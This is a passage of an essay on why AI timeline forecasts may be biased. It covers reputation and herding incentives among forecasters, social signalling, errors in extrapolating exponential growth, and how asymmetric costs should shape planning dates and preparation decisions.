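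Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, tested Lamont's result on a survey that publishes forecasts without names, and got results that contradicted it. Stark thought a difference in the surveys' methods, rather than the use of names, could account for both sets of results. Ottaviani and Sørensen read Stark's study as evidence that forecasters face similar incentives in both kinds of survey.

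Contests also appear to encourage boldness. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang treat analysts as competitors for "all-star" status and for rank within their own firms. Using data from 1991 to 2007, they found that analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than those ahead to make bolder forecasts in the time left. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts. Beginners may be cautious while they have a good position to protect, and take more risks when they are behind.

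Marinovic and colleagues used *Business Week* forecasts of American economic growth from 1972 to 2004 to estimate which incentive was stronger. Forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, when the honest weight was 0.13. Evidence of growth three percentage points above what everyone expected would have led them to raise their forecasts by 0.8 points, when they should have raised them by 0.4. By this estimate, the forecasters were exaggerating, and concern for reputation had almost no effect. But Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern, and that the estimate of exaggeration would be too high if forecasters started from different expectations.

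Statistical tests for herding (moving toward other people's forecasts) and its opposite, exaggeration, are also less reliable than they look. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists 20 earlier studies of economic and business forecasters. Seven found some form of herding, ten found the opposite, two found both and one found neither. Clements shows that random noise in forecasts can produce either result.

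Suppose an economist pays no attention to other people's forecasts. One quarter, a quirk in her model puts her inflation forecast one point above the consensus. The next quarter the quirk is gone, and her forecast falls back. In one common test, which compares the two forecasts, her move toward the consensus counts as herding. In another, which compares her first forecast with actual inflation, she counts as exaggerating because that forecast was too far from the consensus.

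Clements found this pattern in American forecasts from 1981 to 2013. Taken at face value, one test showed that about 60% of inflation forecasters herded, and another showed that about half exaggerated. A third test, which this kind of noise doesn't bias, showed little of either. Clements concluded that the evidence for herding or exaggeration was far from compelling. Noise could also explain some of the exaggeration in the *Business Week* estimate, because it makes forecasters' evidence look less precise and so lowers the estimate of how much weight an honest forecaster would give it.

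Average forecasts can also be too extreme. Halperin and Mazlish found this at every horizon in average economic forecasts from 89 countries, going back as far as 1989. Unusually high forecasts were too high, and unusually low ones too low. This is surprising because averaging honest forecasts should have the opposite effect. They also found that forecasters revised their predictions too little for periods up to a year ahead, and too much for two years or more. The idea that experts stay too close to the consensus therefore fits only the shorter periods.

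### What to expect in other fields

The theory predicts that forecasters will be cautious when they depend on people who judge their individual skill, such as employers and funders, and will exaggerate when most of the reward goes to whoever stands out. A civil servant and a newspaper columnist with the same evidence could therefore publish dates on opposite sides of the one it supports. Forecasters who protect their reputations move their forecasts toward what their own audience expects, so they would give earlier dates in a group that expects an early one.

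Reputation should matter more when the outcome is far off. Marinovic and colleagues observe that if nobody could ever check the outcome, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the consensus. A forecast for 2050 comes close to this case when the forecaster's next job or grant depends on what people think this year, which may be true of some people who forecast AI. But a distant date could also encourage boldness, because forecasters confident in their ability can make a striking prediction long before anyone can prove it wrong.

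Comparing anonymous forecasts with named ones is a more direct test. Without names, forecasts should spread out if concern for reputation has been keeping them near the consensus, and move closer together if forecasters have been exaggerating to get attention. Keynes also described a habit of assuming that the present state of affairs will continue unless there is a specific reason to expect a change, and anonymity would not remove that habit. So if forecasts stayed equally cautious without names, that would suggest the caution came from habit or honest belief rather than concern for reputation.

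Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey Stark had used were more spread out than those in the named survey. They suggest that the anonymous forecasters may have been exaggerating more, but the same difference would appear if the named forecasters had been moving their forecasts toward the consensus. The two panels may also contain different people. People in the industry say that forecasters often give the anonymous survey the forecasts they have already prepared for publication, because changing them is inconvenient. A cleaner experiment would put a new question to a single group of forecasters and choose at random whose names to publish.

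## Whether social signalling shapes AI forecasts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether social signalling shapes AI forecasts, or one that shows an audience the same person giving an early date and a late one. The available evidence consists of testimony, a few small surveys and research on other subjects. It bears on two claims: that people find forecasts of slow AI progress more credible, and that social signalling explains this, meaning that forecasters choose late dates partly for what those dates suggest about themselves. The first could be true without the second, because an audience that already expects AI to arrive late will think better of a forecaster who agrees.

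### Which dates sound respectable

A commenter in a 2019 online discussion wrote that long timelines were the dominant view in AI research, and that many researchers saw them as "appropriately skeptical and more scientifically respectable". Researchers associated early dates with hype, and those who remembered earlier funding collapses feared that the field would lose credibility and money if another bubble burst. The commenter listed four prominent researchers who had said publicly that AGI was far off. One was Hinton, who had made a confident prediction about radiologists two years before.

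Early forecasts could still draw scorn in 2025. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics that July, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

In some groups, the norm favours early dates instead. In an exchange after Cotra's Bio Anchors report, Kokotajlo said that the people whose timelines he respected had medians between about 2 and 40 years away, and that anyone who said 50 or more was "pretty silly". Another commenter objected that Cotra's own report gave a 35% chance that it would take more than 50 years, and that surveys of researchers gave later dates still. The commenter also worried that people were adopting early dates from one another without any public argument for them. The two agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

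Some audiences find slow forecasts more credible than others do. A typical government department probably has more in common with the researchers of 2019 than with Kokotajlo's circle, but nobody has measured this.

Listeners would normally check a forecaster's record, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself. Listeners must therefore rely partly on other cues, and experiments suggest that negativity is one of them.

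In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile had students read excerpts from positive and negative book reviews and rate the reviewers. The students thought the negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert, though less likeable. They did so even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better. In 2019 Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht reported a similar belief about cynics, people who think that self-interest drives nearly everything others do. In four studies, people expected cynics to be cleverer. But among about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of ability.

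Someone who dismisses an AI executive's forecast as a sales pitch is making the kind of cynical argument that impressed people in these studies. The readers who accused Todd of falling for chief executives' hype made the same argument. It can be right, because executives do have something to sell. Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that more able people were cynical only where their society gave them reason to be.

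However, neither set of experiments used forecasts, and it isn't obvious which AI forecast counts as the negative one. Someone who calls AI overrated is negative about the technology, but someone who says that AI will arrive in 2028 and may kill everyone is far more negative about the future. If negativity makes people look clever, it could help the second person at least as much, so the experiments don't predict that people who forecast later dates will look cleverer.

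### The smoke-filled room

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that fear of embarrassment holds back concern about AI. He wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, and began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only three of eight groups of three did. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

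Yudkowsky argued that each student tries not to look panicky while watching the others, who look calm because they are doing the same. An alarm helps mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He thought there would never be an equivalent for AI, because people could always argue about what any advance meant.

He also described a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50–60%, and within months a system had reached about 70%.

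Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had been saying what their audience wanted to hear. Their silence suggests that they hadn't based their long-range dates on a model of near-term progress, but it doesn't show why they preferred late dates. People who predict early dates might have been just as quiet if he had asked them what AI was certain to achieve in two years.

In a long reply to this argument, Katja Grace (2021) tentatively accepted that people act less cautiously when others might judge them for being afraid, but doubted that they wait for an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even when a fire alarm also rang. Grace expected embarrassment to slow the growth of concern about AI but not stop it. Concern would build gradually as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment first.

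Later events fit this account better than Yudkowsky's. He expected the same uncertainty to persist until shortly before AGI, but the median forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that people took the calm of others as evidence that there was no danger, which doesn't involve embarrassment. An AI researcher who learns that most colleagues expect AGI around 2060 can likewise treat their view as evidence and honestly move toward that date. According to a summary of Grace's article on the discussion page for *Beyond fire alarms*, she came to suspect something broader than shame, though many of the possibilities she raised would still make people less cautious when observed.

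The smoke-filled room experiment also concerns visible fear, and people can predict early AGI without showing any. An investor who cheerfully predicts AGI by 2030, for example, doesn't look frightened. If AI forecasting resembles the experiment, embarrassment should hold back warnings more than it holds back optimistic forecasts for the same year.

### Private models and stated views

Kokotajlo applied the argument directly to dates, writing that the wider public finds early timelines crazier and weirder than late ones, so they carry more stigma. A forecaster may lose standing for sounding strange, but that has no effect on when AI arrives. Kokotajlo accepted that some biases favour early dates, but thought that the biases favouring later ones, which come from respectability, dislike of weirdness and optimism, were probably stronger overall.

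He cited a small poll, which he called weak evidence. In an earlier post he had asked readers to imagine that AI researchers in 2020 had a trillion times more computing power, and to estimate the chance that this would be enough for transformative AI. He asked for their "inside view", meaning the answer their own reasoning gave before they adjusted for other people's disagreement, possible bias and things they hadn't thought of. He later reported that people's inside views implied notably shorter timelines than their overall views.

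Kokotajlo's inside view was 99%, but he gave 90% as his overall view because he was trying to be humble and defer somewhat to others. He lowered it to 80% after hearing objections. Cotra's report implied about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that replacing her 50% with 80% would bring the median date for transformative AI forward by roughly ten years.

People in the poll openly reported both answers, and their overall view was what they believed after allowing for the chance that they were wrong, so the poll doesn't show that anyone was hiding a belief. That allowance may be sensible. It would mislead readers only if they treated these forecasts as independent evidence, when each forecaster had already moved toward the others.

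Kokotajlo also said that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet in public, or were evasive about their reasons, because they feared giving others ideas about how to build it. The confidential talk recalled in the dispute over Open Philanthropy is a similar case. Such silence would make public timelines look longer than private ones, but because of fear of speeding up AI rather than concern for prestige.

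*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether experts misjudge what their colleagues think. The survey asked 67 people about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the chance that such systems would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of their own expert group. More accurate guesses could earn them more money.

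| Group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| Experts in philosophy, science and social science | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting experts (7 people) | 30% | 15% |
| Non-experts (4 people) | 32% | 31.5% |

AI experts underestimated how likely their colleagues thought digital minds were, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. Caviola and Saad mention social pressure as one possible reason, since people might hide their forecasts of early dates, making such forecasts seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that participants may have thought they had special insight, believed others were too conservative, or overlooked what kind of person answers such surveys.

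The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people may not know how their own group differs from others. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, whatever their members thought. If everyone had guessed 33% for every group, AI experts would still have guessed 17 points too low and forecasting experts 18 points too high. The question was also about consciousness, and AI experts could hold unusual views on that without holding unusual views about capability.

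### Least drama in climate science

Climate science offers a better-documented case of experts who may have made their forecasts less alarming. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". They attributed this to scientific norms of restraint, scepticism and dispassion, which make anyone who makes a dramatic claim look less like a scientist.

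One of their main cases was the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. These figures left out future rapid changes in ice flow because the panel thought published research gave no basis for estimating them. Readers could easily have missed the omission and taken 59 centimetres as close to the worst case. The panel's next report, in 2013, included an estimate for ice flow and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. Earlier projections had also been low. Satellites showed the sea rising by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, but the panel's best estimate had been under 2.

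In another case, NASA scientists warned in 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. None did, and critics accused them of scaremongering. An experience like that could make scientists reluctant to give the next warning.

There are good reasons to doubt that the bias is general. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that scientists had sometimes predicted too much change, and a set of cases chosen to illustrate underprediction can't establish how common it is. Temperature forecasts don't show the same bias. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 matched what happened. The number rose to 14 after they corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

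The 2007 omission may not have been about reputation either. The panel works by consensus, and its authors could not agree on a number for a process that their models didn't represent. The result still misled people in a predictable direction. AI forecasters can make the same mistake without trying to protect their reputations. They make it when they leave out whatever they can't estimate, such as AI's help with AI research, and present the rest as a best guess.

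The comparison also has limits. AI has no counterpart to the climate panel's line-by-line approval of an agreed text, and AI companies predict fast progress, whereas oil companies did not predict faster warming.

### The rewards for fast forecasts

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that social pressure works mostly the other way. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", she pointed out that a project attracts more money if its leader says it will soon succeed. In 2009 Henry Markram predicted that researchers would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European project he founded secured a budget of more than €1 billion. By 2013 many people considered it a failure. The Japanese government spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and also fell far short of its promises. Taylor cited a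 survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

She also complained that if people say AGI is coming soon but that explaining why would be dangerous, outsiders can't check their reasons. Kokotajlo thought that people's silence was hiding early dates for AGI, but it could also have been hiding weak arguments for those dates.

Taylor also thought that the field punished its critics, as it had Dreyfus. One of her examples was the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's critical reply to Marcus. But Lipton answered that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus. His criticism of Marcus was therefore very unlikely to be a defence of early dates for AGI.

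Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but noted that most people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits. His main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward late dates. An argument that someone could make equally well whether or not a claim was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written the opposite essay honestly. Another commenter responded to Alexander that nonprofits and universities also gain when people think a new technology is dangerous enough to need their advice.

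Other commenters briefly made the opposite case. One suggested that researchers do best by saying that AGI is unrealistic or very far away but narrower AI will have profound effects, because this makes their work sound important without requiring anyone to think about the consequences of AGI. Alexander was right that listing incentives can't show which is stronger. Taylor's account of people's motives also depended on a prior judgement about the technology, since she said she would have written a substantially different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for early AGI convincing.

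That judgement looks worse in hindsight. Six years later, one commenter wrote that AI's boosters were right in 2019 to say that people underrated it, "whatever their incentives".

Philip Tetlock's research suggests that the media reward boldness more than speed. He collected tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades, and published the results in 2005. Experts who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many. Confident experts with simple stories make better media guests than experts who keep qualifying their claims, and the experts most in demand with journalists tended to be less accurate.

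"AGI by 2027" and "AI is a bubble" are both bold claims that make good headlines. Television producers are probably least likely to invite a forecaster like Ord, who gives a median of 2038 and a range of almost a century.

Company leaders have the most to gain from predicting early dates, and Todd found that they were the main group whose forecasts were too early. The error was modest, since a reader who had stretched "in six months" to "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. The leaders' dates fit Taylor's theory, but they also see unreleased models before anyone else, which would lead them to predict earlier dates even if they had nothing to gain.

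### Errors that need no audience

In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in 1903. Yudkowsky uses the story to show how little warning even insiders get, but it also shows that a forecast can be far too slow even when it is made privately to a brother.

Many people could make the same error because they have a poor feel for exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The answer is about 22,000, but two-thirds of people gave a figure less than a tenth of that. Everyday experience with growing quantities did not improve people's estimates. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in 2020 that Americans tended to think that COVID-19 spread linearly, and that correcting this mistake increased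 their support for social distancing.

The bias towards linear extrapolation is a weaker explanation for the forecasts of people who know to look for a doubling time. When the LEAP panel forecast METR's time horizon in spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. If the panel had assumed that the horizon would keep growing by the same number of minutes each month, it would have forecast about 2.3 to 2.6 hours for the end of the year, depending on how fast the horizon had been doubling. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and even the median member of the public forecast 3. Both groups had allowed for exponential growth, but at too slow a rate.

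Expecting a return to the older trend explains those figures better. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours matches the older doubling time of seven months, while a doubling time of four months would have given about 6.3 hours. Someone who thought the two equally likely would have expected about 4.9 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours. Todd's forecasts from early 2025, which were halfway between the two trends, had been a reasonable response to uncertainty, and were too slow because the faster trend continued.

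Todd also admits to misreading progress on a logarithmic scale. If a system's score on a test doubles from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% is to about 20%. Todd had been thinking of it as another two points, which leads to 12%. Over four such steps, a score that starts at 2% reaches 32% by doubling but only 10% by adding two points each time. Scores can't keep doubling near the top of the scale.

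By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the forecasts that followed were more accurate. This is one person's account, and people may not notice when they are protecting their reputations. Still, concern for reputation seems an unlikely explanation for the earlier errors, because Todd had already published an article that readers attacked as hype before giving forecasts that were above the panel's average and still underestimated the pace of progress.

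Surveys provide broader evidence against a wish to look serious as the main cause of conservative forecasts. AI Impacts does not publish researchers' answers under their names, so no researcher could have gained prestige by giving a very late date for mathematical breakthroughs. Members of the public have no reputation as forecasters to lose, yet they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than the experts did. Social influence could still have affected the answers, because people may have absorbed a respectable opinion from others and repeated it in private.

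### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Suppose a group of forecasters has evidence for dates earlier than the consensus. The explanations predict different results if researchers change one condition at a time.

| Cause of slow forecasts | Remove forecasters' names | Pay for accuracy | Show the latest trend, worked out year by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a reputation | Earlier dates | Earlier dates | Little change |
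| Poor feel for exponential growth | No change | Little change | Earlier dates |
| Expecting the older trend to return | No change | Little change | Little change, unless the data show why progress sped up |

Paying forecasters is the least clear of these tests, because money also makes people work harder, and they may correct arithmetic errors that had nothing to do with reputation. It also works only for questions that resolve soon, since a promise of $100 in 2050 won't persuade anyone to risk a job in 2026. Removing names is a clearer test, but forecasters have to believe that nobody will identify them, and in a small field their reasoning may reveal who they are.

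Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. They might not answer a direct question honestly, so social scientists would use a list experiment. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same four and a fifth, such as "AGI will probably arrive by 2030". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of people agree with the fifth statement, but nobody can tell which ones. If only 25% say they agree when asked by name, about 15% are hiding their view. Running the same test with "AGI will probably not arrive this century" would show whether people at AI companies hide a belief that AGI is far off.

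An experiment could test whether a forecaster's AGI date affects how competent readers think the forecaster is. All readers would see the same biography and reasoning, but a random half would see a date of 2030 and the rest 2050. Each date would need a cheerful and an alarming version, to separate the effect of the date from the effect of a gloomy tone. Reliably detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 readers for each date.

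Readers might rate the 2050 forecaster higher simply because they think 2050 is more likely. To separate that from bias, researchers could show readers two forecasters with equally good Brier scores on the same past questions, one who usually expected too much progress and one who usually expected too little. If readers trusted the second forecaster more, the forecasters' Brier scores would not justify that preference.

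## How unequal stakes should change a decision

A Brier score penalises a forecaster equally, on average, for stating a probability five points too high or five points too low. But the people who act on the forecast may suffer far more from one error than the other. Someone who expects the drive to the airport to take 40 minutes may allow 70, because missing the flight is worse than waiting at the gate. Similarly, an official can believe that dangerous AI will probably arrive around 2040 and still want safeguards ready by 2030.

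### Choosing a date to plan for

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger pointed out in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* that classical prediction theory assumed the cost of an error grows with its square, whether the forecast is too high or too low. He noted that in business and economics an error in one direction often costs more than an equal error in the other, which economists call asymmetric loss. He suggested adding a fixed correction to the forecast to move it away from the more expensive error.

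In the simplest case, the cost rises steadily with the size of the error. Suppose that each year of being ready too late costs *a*, and each year of being ready too early costs *b*. Let *F* be the probability that AI will have arrived by the planning date. Postponing that date slightly makes things worse at the rate *a* if AI has already arrived, and saves money at the rate *b* if it hasn't. At the best date, the expected harm and the expected saving are equal:

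*aF* = *b*(1 − *F*)

*F* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If both errors are equally bad, *F* is 1/2 and the planner should use the median. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, *F* is 1/10, so the planner should use the 10th percentile. The table applies the formula to Ord's timeline for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned.

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Chance that AI arrives by the planning date | Date to plan for |
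|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 10% | 2029 |
| Four times as much | 20% | 2031 |
| The same | 50% | 2038 |
| One-ninth as much | 90% | About 2126 |

All four dates follow from the same belief. Planning for 2029 while expecting 2038 is conservative in the engineer's sense. The last row might suit a company that would go bankrupt if it built data centres too early. In practice, that company would not treat this forecast as a reason to build them.

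A disagreement about medians can matter less than it seems to. Kokotajlo's timeline from spring 2026, for a somewhat different kind of AI, had a median of 2030 and a 10th percentile of 2027. Ord's median is eight years later, but planners who thought being late was nine times as bad as being early would use the 10th percentile of either forecast, and those dates are only two years apart. Ord's later median gives them little extra time because his forecast covers such a wide range of dates.

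The right margin depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If the possible dates follow a bell curve, the 10th percentile falls 3.8 years before the median when the standard deviation is 3 years, and 12.8 years before it when the standard deviation is 10 years. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* shows that the best correction generally changes over time as the uncertainty does, and Granger described a fixed correction as useful but sub-optimal. A rule such as "always subtract ten years" would be too cautious when forecasters know a lot and not cautious enough when they know little.

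### Deciding whether to prepare now

Officials often have to decide whether to pay for a particular programme this year, which is a choice between two actions. Suppose that preparing costs *C*, that an early arrival of AI would cause an average loss of *L* if nobody had prepared, and that preparation would avert a share *r* of that loss. If early arrival has probability *p*, the expected loss without preparation is *pL*. Preparing reduces it by *prL*, so it is worth the money when *prL* is greater than *C*, or when

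*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Suppose preparing for an event costs $1 million, and the event would cause a $100 million loss, a fifth of which preparation would avert. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of the event is above 1/(0.2 × 100), or 5%. It can therefore make sense to prepare for an unlikely event.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 8% but says 3%. At 8%, preparation would avert an expected loss of 1.6 for a cost of 1, so the official should prepare. At 3%, it would avert only 0.6, so the official should not. Yet the same words can describe both forecasts. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, which Parker reproduces in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, "unlikely" means 0 to 33% and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%. A minister told only that early arrival was "very unlikely" couldn't tell whether the probability was high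 enough to justify preparing.

Real forecasts have differed by this much. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI's gold medal was harmless, but if it had been a danger with the costs above, a government would have prepared for it only if it had followed the experts' forecast rather than the superforecasters'.

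The mistake would be hard to detect from a forecaster's record. If the right probability is 8%, saying 3% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. Over 20 independent questions like this, there is a 19% chance that none of the events happens, in which case a forecaster who said 3% each time will score better than one who correctly said 8%. A forecaster who lowers a probability a little to protect their reputation could therefore reverse a decision without noticeably worsening their score.

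### Who should weigh the harm

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should consider the harm a mistake would do. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid doing so. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

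The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". By Rudner's reasoning, a government adviser who accepts that AGI won't arrive by 2030 has made a judgement about values as well as evidence, because they have decided that the remaining chance of error is tolerable.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a physician to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because it gives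 the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the vet and the physician can each decide whether it is high enough for their patient.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who says a hypothesis has a probability of 8% accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is 8%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that one either, but he admitted that his view didn't resemble ordinary science. Physics books, for example, print Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability. AI forecasters can follow Jeffrey's advice more easily, since many already publish probabilities.

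The most practical objection to Jeffrey is that scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrated this with research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours in the same tissue. In 1990 a panel of seven settled its disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while calling them all harmless may leave the public exposed.

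Researchers also had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. The study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer, so finding no effect at the lowest dose didn't show that a safe dose exists. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States. Officials can't weigh the risks of scientists' choices if they never see them, so Douglas concluded that scientists must consider the foreseeable harm of errors when making those choices. She didn't think this allowed anyone to believe a claim because they wanted it to be true.

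AI forecasters make similar choices, as Cotra did about the rate of algorithmic progress, and anyone who grades a forecast has to decide whether a near miss counts. If underestimating AI would do more harm than overestimating it, Douglas's argument could be read as a reason to assume faster progress. Forecasters could instead report a wider range, which is the kind of solution Betz (2013) recommends in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by stating their uncertainties and wording their findings carefully, as the climate panel does.

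That leaves less room for values but probably doesn't remove them. The usual rejoinder, as Parker describes it, is that any estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain. A scientist who offers one has judged that the remaining doubt is too small to matter, and whether it matters depends on the consequences of being wrong. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Advisers often have to express their beliefs in terms policymakers can use, such as "medium confidence" or "high confidence". When a belief falls between the two, the adviser has to pick one, and Steele argues that this choice involves a view about what would follow from each.

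These replies are good reasons to let the stakes influence how hard forecasters work on a question, how wide a range they report and whether they use numbers or words. They are much weaker reasons for changing a number the forecaster has already worked out. A forecaster who believes 8% and can say 8% doesn't need value judgements to settle what the evidence leaves open. Changing the number also prevents officials from applying the public's values instead of the forecaster's. Voters can remove a minister for taking too many risks, but they can't see a preference for caution that someone has built into a probability.

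### Should forecasters lean early?

Some people might still want forecasters to give earlier dates than they believe, because officials don't always use probabilities sensibly. For example, if an official should act on a 5% risk but ignores anything below 10%, a forecaster who believes the risk is 8% could get the right decision by saying 12%, but not by telling the truth.

If a forecaster announces an earlier date to allow for the stakes, a careful official will allow for them a second time. Suppose the forecaster's median is 2040, with a standard deviation of four years, and both the forecaster and the official think preparing too late is nine times as bad as preparing too early. The forecaster announces the 10th percentile, about 2035, as the expected date. The official takes it for a median, subtracts another five years for safety and plans for 2030. The forecaster actually believes AI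 has only about a 0.5% chance of arriving by then. The plan would be right only if preparing too late were about 190 times as bad as preparing too early, which neither of them believes.

The same double counting can occur with probabilities. A forecaster who believes 2% might say 6% because being unprepared would be so bad, but the official's 5% threshold already accounts for that. The official then prepares, spending 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.4, and is worse off by 0.6 on average. The official would be worse off by the same amount on average if a forecaster who believed 8% said 3% and the official therefore didn't prepare.

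Leaning also damages trust, including trust in people who don't do it. Suppose an official learns that half of all forecasters triple their probabilities to encourage caution, but can't tell which ones. A forecast of 6% could then be an honest 6% or a tripled 2%. If the two are equally likely, the official's best estimate is 4%, which is below the threshold. An honest forecaster whose 6% should have led to action can no longer persuade the official without exaggerating too.

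People who discover that a forecaster leans in one direction may not believe the lean was meant to protect the public. Marinovic and colleagues note that competition and concern for reputation can also make forecasters behave as if errors in one direction were worse, so an outsider who sees repeated misses in the same direction can't easily tell whether the forecaster is protecting the public or acting out of self-interest.

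A hidden lean also makes a track record hard to interpret. *Forecast Evaluations* recommends scoring a forecast with a measure that weights errors as its author did. Someone who deliberately names an early date should lose fewer points for being a year early than for being a year late. But if forecasters reveal those weights only afterwards, they can excuse any premature prediction as a "safety margin". Statisticians can sometimes infer a forecaster's lean from many past forecasts and their outcomes, but nobody has such a record for AGI.

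Forecasters can get most of the benefit of leaning without these problems by labelling what they publish. People can check a date marked "10th percentile" over many forecasts. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, recommended that forecasters generally supply the whole predicted distribution. Each reader can then choose the percentile that fits their own costs. For the official who ignores everything below 10%, a forecaster could give the probability as 8% and separately advise that this is high enough to justify preparing if the official accepts the stated costs.

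### Where the formulas run out

The threshold formula produces strange results when the stakes are enormous. If the loss is 1 million instead of 100 and the other figures stay the same, the formula implies preparing for anything with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance. Jeffrey found the same pattern in Socrates' argument that people should seek knowledge even if they will probably fail. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, the search makes sense even when the chance of success is 1 in 1,000. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as though God exists because the possible reward is so great, works the same way.

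Nobody can tell whether a forecaster who says 1 in 200,000 should have said 1 in 20 million, and an imaginative person can always describe a larger disaster. Anyone who accepted every argument based on a tiny chance of a huge disaster would soon run out of money. The case for preparing for early AI need not depend on probabilities this small, because even Davidson's priors gave AGI a 1% to 18% chance of arriving by 2036. But *L*, the average loss from an early arrival, can include a very unlikely catastrophe. If only one early arrival in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, that catastrophe should add just a thousandth of the loss it would cause to *L*.

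Another response to huge stakes is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which statisticians call the minimax rule. Jeffrey called it a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism", where "conservatism" means caution, because it amounts to assuming that the probabilities are as unfavourable to us as possible. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise but said that nobody had explained when.

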